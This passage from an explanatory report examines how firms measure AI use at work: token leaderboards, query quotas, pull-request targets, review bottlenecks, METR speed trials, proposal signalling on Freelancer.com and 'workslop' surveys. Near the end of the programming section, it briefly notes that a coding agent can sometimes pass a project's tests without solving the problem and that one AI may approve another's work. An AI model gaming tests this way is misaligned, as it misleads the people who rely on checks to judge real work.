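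Remarks by executives probably encouraged this. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of them. Neither remark establishes whether token spending tracks output.

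In June 2026, Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, told SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, that he expected "demonstrates AI fluency" to become a rated competency in a meaningful share of large companies' performance reviews within 12 months, based partly on usage volume. Paul accepted that employers need to know whether staff use the tools, but thought that using "tokens per quarter" as a performance metric encourages people to use AI for show.

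Meta's and Amazon's leaderboards did not last long. Meta's Claudeonomics disappeared two days after The Information reported on it. According to a notice on the dashboard, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked to by the company. Gergely attributes the closure to a backlash on social media and suspects that Meta had noticed the waste. Meta also had a separate official dashboard of software engineers' token use, according to The Information. Gaming is more clearly linked to the closure at Amazon, which had reportedly shut its board by June. Some employees there had used AI agents for unnecessary tasks, and costs had reportedly risen without a matching gain for the business.

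### Employees who exaggerate

Employees can also exaggerate to their managers how much, or how well, they use AI. Four recent surveys asked American workers about this, and companies that sell to employers paid for all of them. McEachran (2026), in *Faking it*, reports one by Visier, which sells workforce analytics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, covers one by WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software. GCheck's *The Automation Anxiety Report* (2026) comes from a background-check company, and TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* describes a survey by Howdy.com, a technology recruiter.

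| Who paid | Date | People surveyed | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howdy.com | 2025 | Employees | Lying about using AI | About 17% |
| GCheck | April 2026 | 1,500 | Lying about or exaggerating their AI skills | 63% |
| WalkMe | August 2026 | 2,037 | Pretending to know AI in a meeting | 28% |
| Visier | September 2026 | 1,000 | Exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders | 48% |

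Much of the difference between the surveys' figures probably comes from the wording of the questions, since more people will have exaggerated a skill at some point than have bluffed through a meeting. WalkMe's survey is the most useful for judging the trend, because the company had asked the same question a year earlier, when 45% said yes. The fall since then is some evidence against the idea that pressure to use AI is increasing pretence. However, Visier's principal researcher, Andrea Derler, found that employees were more likely to exaggerate if their employer had set a mandate or if they felt that their use of AI affected how the employer judged them.

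In GCheck's survey, 64% of workers said that no employer had ever verified their AI skills, and 29% said they would present themselves more honestly if employers made clear what they would verify. GCheck sells background checks, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

All four surveys asked about use or skill, but managers presumably care more about the benefit, which employees can overstate without meaning to. In WalkMe's survey, 90% of workers felt confident using AI, but only 25% said it worked on the first try. Half had spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand. GoTo, which sells communications and IT support software, surveyed 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that they saved more than two hours a day with AI and that 60% felt pressure to use it to be more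 productive. Lazer and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found that only a third of American workers both used AI at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The two surveys covered different groups, but a gap that large is a reason to distrust savings reported by people who feel they ought to be saving time.

Pressure to use AI seems to be greatest on people early in their careers. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals feel it. Admitting to AI use may also count against them. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors trusted the reports of 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had, without judging the quality of the work. An employee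 who is pressed to use AI but distrusted for using it does best to show plenty of use on the dashboard and hide it in the report, so the safest way to meet an AI-use target may be to spend tokens on work that nobody will read.

### The case for targets

Despite the padding at MedTech Corp, many employees tried a tool that they had ignored when it was optional. In April 2025, the first full month of the 200-query target, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, about twice as many as had tried it in March. Because the rule began in every branch on the same day, Gong and colleagues have no comparison group and don't claim to have measured its effect. Some of these employees might have tried the assistant eventually, but a jump of that size right after the order is hard to explain any other way.

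About 69% of queries made under the 200 target were new and related to work. Some of the off-task queries may also have been useful practice, since someone who gets a decent wedding speech from the assistant may then use it for a customer letter.

The case for a modest target is stronger. First-time use rose briefly when branches lowered the target to 100, so the lower target does not seem to have put off new users. Employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate also made fewer repeated and off-task queries after the change, which suggests that the quota of 200 had led even willing users to pad their query counts.

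A leaderboard can have a similar early benefit. Shopify, the e-commerce company, built one in 2025, when AI programming tools were weaker and developers had less reason to try them. Gergely thinks the leaderboard encouraged them to experiment. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, said the company has since renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people don't compete for the top place. If someone's spending spikes within a day, the system can cut off their access until they confirm that the spike was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs.

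Thawar also asks the highest spenders what they are building, so anyone using tokens just to look productive would have to explain it. Thawar has found cost per token more interesting than total spending, because people with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work. This is an executive's account of the company's own system, and the system relies on somebody senior understanding the answers. Asking a few heavy users about their projects is also much easier than reviewing the 200 queries a month that MedTech Corp demanded from each of 5,000 people.

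## What commits, pull requests and tokens measure in AI-assisted programming

Programming leaves a much fuller record than the sales work at MedTech Corp, and probably than any other office work. Software logs how much AI a programmer uses, each change to the code, who checked it and whether anyone later undid it. Researchers can therefore see what a metric captures and much of what it leaves out.

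### From a saved change to a release

Programmers on a team keep their code in shared stores called repositories. When a programmer saves a set of changes, the software records a commit, with its author, its date and the lines added and removed. To propose adding finished changes to the shared code, the programmer opens a pull request. Colleagues review the changes, comment on them, and either approve them or ask for revisions before anyone merges them. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can undo it with another change, called a revert. The team periodically sends the merged changes to users as a release.

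Every step in AI-assisted programming produces a number, but the units have no fixed size. One programmer makes five commits for a job that another puts in one, and a pull request can correct a spelling mistake or add a payment system.

Lines of code are the best-known early metric. Managers adopted them because they were easy to count, according to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026). Critics objected that the count penalised programming languages that do more in fewer lines and encouraged padding. A programmer who replaces 200 tangled lines with 20 clear ones has improved the product, but the net count is minus 180 lines. The metric survived because a program's size tracks the effort behind it closely enough to help estimate costs. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for Google's DORA research programme on software teams,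 calls lines of code, commit frequency and now token counts "vanity metrics".

Lines of code at least measure something the programmer produced, whereas tokens measure what the programmer used. The provider bills for tokens even if the exchange produces nothing.

### Token spending at JetBrains

JetBrains makes software for programmers, and its own engineers use AI coding agents through an internal gateway that logs every call. Agarwal and colleagues matched five weeks of these logs, from 29 June to 2 August 2026, to the commits of 404 engineers. The company had set no target for token use, so engineers had little reason to inflate it.

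A simple comparison of heavy and light users would mix up too many things. Someone who spends a lot and commits a lot may be on a busier team, or just like working through agents. The researchers therefore compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks, using the equation

expected tokens = exp(c + d·log(commits) + t)

Here c is the engineer's usual level of spending and t is anything that affected everyone that week, such as a new model. One such model arrived during the study and accounted for 45% of all spending within two weeks. d measures how spending changes with output. If d were 1, an engineer would use twice as many tokens in a week with twice as many commits.

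The estimate for d was 0.26, so a week with twice the usual commits used only about 20% more tokens (2^0.26 ≈ 1.2). A week with twice the usual tokens had about 10% more commits, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 25%.

Commits are a rough measure of a week's work, which makes their relationship with spending look weaker than it is. When the researchers used lines changed to correct for this, d rose to 0.48, still only about half the value expected if spending and output rose in proportion. The output did not simply arrive later, since spending and commits were most closely related on the same day and the relationship disappeared after about four working days.

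Agarwal and colleagues sorted engineers' weeks into five bands by number of commits. Within each band, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Four work metrics (commits, lines changed, commits linked to bug reports, and days with a commit) explained 38% of the differences in token use between engineers and 13% of the differences between one engineer's weeks. Knowing who the engineer was explained 79%, but this figure comes from an easier test because the researchers didn't check it against held-out data. Heavy token use seems to reflect an engineer's working habits more than how productive the week was.

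Part of the reason is that an agent usually has to receive the earlier conversation and the relevant files again at every turn. The median call had about 400 times as many input tokens as output tokens. Long sessions therefore become expensive even if the agent writes very little. In weeks when engineers spent more than their commits would predict, 31% of their calls came in sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in their other weeks.

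### What commits leave out

Spending without commits can be useful, because commits don't record design, code review, research or attempts that an engineer sensibly abandoned. They also don't measure code quality. Agarwal and colleagues could not see what each call was for, so they put bounds on the share of spending unrelated to commits. The lower estimate, the share of tokens used in weeks with no commits, was about 4%. The upper estimate, from a curve fitted to each engineer's weeks, was about two fifths. It is deliberately high, since it includes the fixed amount spent on any use of an agent and the spending in weeks when the engineer wrote the code by hand.

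An anonymous company survey gives some idea of what the remainder is used for. In 89% of their evaluations of the two coding agents, technical staff had used the agent that week for something other than coding, most often analysing data, brainstorming or research. Some described repairing code they had never seen before or trying things they would otherwise have put off. Asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". That answer is not very useful to a manager, because a failed experiment can save months or waste an afternoon. About half of the comments on lost time described wrong, misleading or poor output.

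Some analytics companies sell a ratio, token cost per merged pull request, as the return on AI spending. Agarwal and colleagues show that the equivalent ratio for commits misleads even when nobody is trying to game it. A week with twice the usual commits uses only 1.2 times the tokens, so a busy week alone makes an engineer look more efficient, with a cost per commit 40% lower than usual. The ratio also counts commits written by hand, which use no tokens, as a return on AI. In weeks on the newer model, cost per commit rose by about 45%. Of the 34 engineers with the highest cost per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were still in the highest-cost group in even-numbered weeks.

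The study can't show what a spending target would do, because engineers chose their own spending. If the association were causal, making someone double their token use would produce about 10% more commits. A target would probably produce a smaller gain, since MedTech Corp's staff met theirs partly by repeating themselves. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet". JetBrains is also an unusual place to study because it sells AI coding tools, so some of the spending may have been engineers testing the company's own agents. Some of the researchers also work there.

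### A company told to double its pull requests

Pull requests are a better candidate for a target than tokens, because a colleague normally has to approve each one. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed business software company emailed its research and development staff with a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories, so it was close to a best case for AI.

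By April 2026, the tenth month after the email, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The increase was slightly larger among developers who had been there throughout, so hiring faster developers does not explain it. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests grew to about 1.7 times their earlier number over the same months, so the AI cost of each one rose from under $2 to about $19. That is still much less than an hour of a programmer's time costs, and a firm could reasonably pay it if the changes were worth having.

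How much of the doubling came from AI is less clear. He and colleagues used the same difference-in-differences method as the MedTech Corp study, but measured the effect of each developer's adoption of AI instead of a lower target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with heavier use to about 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models, AI review or something unrelated to AI, so the researchers estimated that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level. Two more cautious versions of the method gave smaller gains, one of which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain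 12% in older ones.

### Was the extra output empty?

A public target gives people an obvious way to cheat, which is to split one change into several. He and colleagues ran four checks for this and for other ways of meeting the target without doing more, and all four came out against gaming:

- **Timing.** Output hardly moved when the email went out. It rose when each developer took up AI.
- **Size.** The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common.
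- **Type.** At the usage levels of April 2026, new features had grown 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. Routine maintenance grew no faster than the total.
- **Hours.** Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

This is good evidence that developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and it counts against any general claim that targets produce only padding. The contrast with MedTech Corp makes sense, because a query there needed nobody's approval and repeating one didn't harm the sender, whereas a pointless pull request wastes a colleague's time and has the author's name on it.

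The checks are weaker against other kinds of low-value output. The size check rules out splitting but not bloat, because it uses lines of code and AI can write 61 lines where a person would have written 35. The researchers also can't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The timing check is limited too, because much of the increase came in early 2026, a few months before the deadline, when a last push to reach the target would look much like the effect of better models. The researchers acknowledge that the checks don't show how much the added code accomplishes.

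The share of pull requests that developers reverted stayed flat or fell slightly, even though the company's total volume tripled and AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end. This is reassuring, but a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. Reverts also don't capture service failures, or code that works today but that nobody will be able to modify next year.

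### The review bottleneck

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

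People who still reviewed pull requests commented on a smaller share of them. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may mean that the change was fine, and AI reviewers may catch some faults that tired colleagues miss. However, people also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it, and they don't learn that from an automated check.

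None of this appeared in the count of merged pull requests. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that careful review would suffer under such a target. The volume alone could have had the same effect, so the case doesn't show whether the target or the volume mattered more.

The bottleneck isn't peculiar to this company. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that are customers of Jellyfish, an engineering analytics company. They compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms took up coding agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). Both found that the gains shrink as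 code moves towards users:

| Change after adopting AI agents | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +140% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Finished work | +20% (releases) | No significant change (tasks resolved) |

The first column is for agents that work alongside the developer, and it includes the effect of the autocomplete tools that people usually adopted first. The second is much lower, partly because Chen and Stratton measured adoption by whole firms, where many engineers may hardly have used the tool. Their estimate for finished work rules out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

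Demirer and colleagues put a number on the bottleneck, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and a value this low means that they mostly have to grow together. A small calculation shows how tight the limit is. In the standard formula, with the two inputs weighted equally (an assumption made here for illustration), final output is

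Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what AI helps to produce, H is the human work of reviewing, integrating and releasing it, and both start at 1. If A rises to 8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to only 1.26. Raising A to a million would add almost nothing more. If H then doubles, Y goes to about 2.5. Once code is this cheap, a firm gains far more from another competent reviewer than from any further increase in code, and a target for code volume pushes people in the wrong direction.

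He and colleagues found that reverts stayed flat, but other data on quality are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from May 2026 on 22,000 developers, collected by the analytics vendor Faros AI. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. Faros sells tools for spotting such problems, and its figures lack the controls that He and colleagues used, but incidents are closer to what users experience than reverts are. Both sets of results could be right if the company with the mandate, which had newer code and invested heavily in automated review, handled the volume better than most.

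### METR's trials of developer speed

Output counts can rise because people do more work or because they count it differently. Timing a task defined in advance avoids part of this problem, and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done this several times.

In METR's first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the slowdown is now a historical result. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times still matters, because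 most figures on time saved at work come from asking people.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. The researchers consider both estimates unreliable because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI kept dropping out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. It thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured and had grown further by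 early 2026.

METR has since moved towards other methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The two differ because people take on unimportant tasks when AI makes them quick. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project. Workers produce this low-value output without an employer asking for it or a metric rewarding it. The answers on value may be too high as well. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that their work had become at least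 ten times as valuable. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Estimates from logs may also overstate the gain. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate that Claude Code made seven of METR's technical staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for in January 2026. The researcher treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since doing one kind of task in a tenth of the time doesn't mean people produce ten times the value.

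The newest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November that gave every participant the same task, to make a program for training AI models run faster within eight hours. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured how fast the program ran, so writing more code did not in itself improve a participant's result. It compares two models rather than AI with no AI, but it suggests that studies ending in early 2026 understate what current tools can do.

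METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, but it measures results rather than activity, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI-assisted programming produces mainly padding.

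### How near the studies come to value

Value here means what the software does for the people who use it or the firm that sells it, and none of these studies measures that directly. Demirer and colleagues come closest with a comparison of four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. If developers had been making many things that people wanted, total usage ought to have risen at least a little.

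But usage is an imperfect measure too. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may only take users from a worse one. A security repair or a faster payment system can be very valuable even if people don't open the product more often. Most commercial software, including the kind the mandate company sells, never reaches an app store. A release, like a pull request, counts as one whether it contains a new product or a single correction.

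Adopting AI seems to have caused a real increase in code, and the additional code was not mostly fake, at least at a firm with good tools where colleagues could see it. But a firm that merges twice as many pull requests is unlikely to produce twice as much value. In the broad samples, finished work rose by a fifth or less, while the code behind it grew much more. Most likely, AI removed the constraint on writing code, and work piled up at the next stage, where people have to decide whether a change is right and whether anybody needs it.

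That reading could soon be out of date. Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026 and He and colleagues' in April, and by then AI was already doing much of the reviewing at the mandate company. If automated review becomes good enough to trust, the bottleneck may ease, and merged changes may come closer to finished work. The bottleneck could also only appear to ease, with one AI system approving what another has written, since an agent can sometimes satisfy a project's tests without solving the problem. The number of merged pull requests would rise in both cases.

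## Polished AI text and the work it leaves to the reader

Code has to run, and colleagues or software usually check it before release. The only check on a memo or a client report is usually somebody reading it, and readers take shortcuts. A clear document that dealt with their particular question used to take time to write, so they could assume that the writer had given the question some thought. A language model can now produce such a document in seconds, so readers can no longer infer much about the writer from its polish. Those who want to know whether the content is sound have to check it themselves, which can take more time than the sender saved.

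### What a tailored proposal used to reveal

The best evidence on the loss of information comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The platform's click records showed them how long each applicant had spent applying, which employers could not see.

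They measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and submitting a proposal. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half. (About 30% of applications had no usable time, and the analyses of effort leave them out.) To measure the signal, meaning what an employer could see in the text, they had a language model mark each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five of these asked whether the freelancer had engaged with this particular job, for example by showing an understanding of its goal. The other four covered things that a freelancer could write once and reuse, such as relevant experience and clear English. The score was

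s = (18/28) × (2 × custom + generic)

where "custom" is the total for the five job-specific criteria and "generic" the total for the other four. The highest possible score is 18. A proposal copied almost word for word from another by the same person got zero for the custom part. On a small sample, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

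Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked as signals. Freelancers scored higher when they spent longer on a proposal, and employers were willing to pay for a higher score. Freelancers with higher scores were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, and controlling for time spent reduced that link by about two fifths.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
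| Change in score when the same freelancer spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the platform's AI tool, −0.24 with it |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star finish per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |

Most of the "after" figures come from March to July 2024. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average. Among these proposals, those that took longer to write scored lower, perhaps because people edited out some of the tailoring, though that is a guess. Galdin and Silbert could not see who used ChatGPT or other outside tools, so the group without the platform's tool includes some AI-written proposals.

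After ChatGPT, proposal scores varied more than before, but employers paid less attention to the differences, and they had good reason to. Time spent on the application still predicted how well the job went. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent twice as long on an application were 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, and afterwards they were 3.2 points more likely. But employers could no longer identify these more careful applicants. The job results cover only freelancers who were hired, which probably makes the links between applications and results look weaker than they are.

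Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and loses by modelling the market before ChatGPT and then removing all written proposals. Freelancers in the top fifth for ability then win jobs 19% less often, those in the bottom fifth win them 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. Employers in the model can't easily replace the lost signal, because the other things they see, such as an applicant's reputation on the platform, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able freelancers also tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers choose on price.

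In this model, employers hire less able people but pay them less, and come out slightly ahead, by less than 1%. If that is right, the loss falls mainly on the people whose care used to show, and employers have little reason to restore the signal. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, and it infers ability from people's bids and effort instead of testing it. More than 99.9% of applications came from people who had never worked for that employer. Inside a firm, the loss should be smaller, because a manager who has known an analyst for years has plenty of other evidence. It is probably largest there for new recruits and for anyone whose work goes mainly to strangers in other departments.

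### When rewarding polish reduces real work

Employers on Freelancer.com gave writing less weight once it became easy to produce. Readers who keep rewarding polish can do more harm, according to *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026), which models academic journals facing a flood of easily produced papers. In the model, an author divides effort between substance and presentation, and reviewers respond to both.

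The condition for harm follows from how the two kinds of effort compete. Let s₁ be the reward that reviewers give for a unit of substance and s₂ the reward for a unit of polish. Let κ be how costly polish is to produce, and ρ how much work on polish gets in the way of work on substance. The reward for polish induces about s₂/κ more of it, which makes each unit of substance harder to produce by ρ·s₂/κ. Authors therefore put more into substance only if s₁ is larger than that, or

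s₂/s₁ < κ/ρ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The threshold is then 2, so reviewers who value polish 0.8 times as much as substance still encourage real work. If AI cuts κ to 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.6, and the same reviewers now discourage it. An appraisal panel that has always given some credit for a well-presented report could therefore start discouraging real work without changing how it judges reports.

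The result holds ρ fixed, which is the assumption most open to doubt. If AI does the polishing while the author does the research, polish may stop competing with substance. In that case ρ also falls, and the threshold need not fall. In an office, much depends on whether people spend the time they save on substance or on producing another document.

Reviewers can't necessarily correct the problem by using their judgement. When abler authors also produce more polished work, a reviewer trying to judge quality accurately has a reason to give polish some weight. In the model, that weight can rise as polish becomes easier to produce. Bichler and Gopal therefore see growing value in committing to ignore presentation, even though this makes assessments somewhat less accurate. They also cite an experiment in which economists rated language-edited versions of working papers more highly than the originals,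 although the editing may also have made the contribution easier to see.

Easier writing also affects whose work gets read. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers with limited attention deciding which papers to check. As writing takes less effort, they check a narrower band of authors in the middle of the reputation scale, ignoring unknown authors and trusting well-known ones. The band widens again if AI reduces the attention needed for checking fast enough. In the example where that attention falls twice as fast as the effort of writing, readers eventually check everyone. In a firm, the equivalent risk is that readers ignore a new analyst's report and accept a director's without checking it.

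Some people now fake the signs of effort that AI removes. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes a worker, newly moved from manual labour to administration, who edits AI-written reports before sending them. The worker takes out filler, replaces words they would not normally use, and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues "know I'm human". The worker also feared that flawless reports would raise colleagues' expectations. The editing takes effort but does not make the reports more useful.

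### The workslop surveys

People who receive AI-generated work may have to repair it as well as judge it. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a Harvard Business Review article by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), introduced the word "workslop" for work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. The team came from Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025.

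The survey asked how much of the work respondents had received from colleagues in the past month appeared to be AI-generated content that "looks like it completes a task at work" but is unhelpful, low quality "and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". The question, reproduced in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025), added that such work might have looked good but been too long, hard to read or fancy. It did not use the word "workslop".

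A later preprint, *Workslop*, reports a survey of 962 full-time desk workers in the United States.

| | 2025 survey | Later preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Had received some in the past month | 40% | 38% |
| Had sent some | 53% | 52.7% |
| Time recipients lost | 1 hour 56 minutes per instance | 3.4 hours a month |

The two surveys agree closely, but they don't amount to independent confirmation. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp research scientist, worked on both.

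Respondents to the 2025 survey estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was of this kind. Most of it passed between colleagues at the same level, but 18% went to managers and 16% came from them, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About half of recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability, and 42% trusted the sender less. A third told teammates or supervisors about it.

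The preprint suggests that a minority of colleagues cause most of the trouble. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026), a philosophical analysis that cites figures from a version of the preprint, reports that recipients had received such work from 2.2 colleagues on average, about one in five of those they regularly worked with.

### Who sends it

In the preprint, sending workslop was associated with high trust in AI, little say over one's own use of it, encouragement from the organisation to use it, and low psychological safety, meaning that people don't feel able to admit doubts or mistakes at work.

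The link with trust makes sense, because people who trust an answer are less likely to check it. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports a separate research team's finding that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. It also describes AI errors in a report costing A$440,000 from the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte.

Having little say over AI use and feeling unsafe speaking up plausibly make each other worse. Someone whose employer wants AI used in every task will sometimes have to use it for a task it does badly. If they feel safe saying so, a colleague may help or the manager may drop the requirement. Otherwise, they will probably send what the AI produced.

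Encouragement to use AI is the factor most relevant to employers that set AI-use targets. Liebscher named indiscriminate encouragement as one of the strongest predictors of workslop, according to AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*. In the 2025 research, 41% of employees said that their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining how or why. These are correlations from self-reports, and people who send poor work may be inclined to blame pressure from above. The quota at MedTech Corp is better evidence that pressure causes the problem, because repeated and off-task queries fell when the firm halved its target. But those queries went to an AI assistant, and no colleague had to read them.

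BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, a promotional infographic, tells employers that team trust reduces workslop by 61% and that a confident attitude to AI halves it. It then recommends BetterUp's platform as the way to develop both. The survey can't show that buying the platform would develop either.

### What colleagues expect of each other

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 knowledge workers at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534 more about the qualities they valued in colleagues and in AI. The survey also asked what people owe one another when they share work done with AI. In their answers, 187 people (18.9% of those counted on this point) said that AI had shifted work to whoever received the output. The researchers organised the answers into an "AI work etiquette" for preparing work, sharing it and taking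 responsibility for it.

Meeting these obligations lets recipients check a document faster, because they know which parts AI wrote and which parts the sender has verified. But admitting to AI use reduces trust in the sender, as the experiments with supervisors showed, and Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study in which it also made people seem less competent. The sample comes from a single company that sells AI tools, where AI was already part of everyday work, so the 18.9% may not apply elsewhere.

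### How far to trust the figures

All these figures rely on people's own reports. Recipients had to remember a month of incoming work, guess which items AI had produced and estimate how long they had spent on each. Estimates of how many people send workslop also differ. BetterUp says that 53% of employees admit to sending some. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* reports that 18% of those who use AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. The first figure may include anyone who thought a small part of their output might qualify. Niederhoffer told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the 53% was probably under-reported (*What is workslop?*), but the lower figure shows how much the result can depend on how the question is asked.

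The survey question also asked people to count AI-generated work only if they agreed it was bad, so nobody could report receiving useful AI-generated work. Collins objects that the survey had no comparison with what the same colleagues would have sent without AI, and points out that people wrote poor memos long before AI existed. Someone who uses AI to produce a careless report might have written an even worse one without it.

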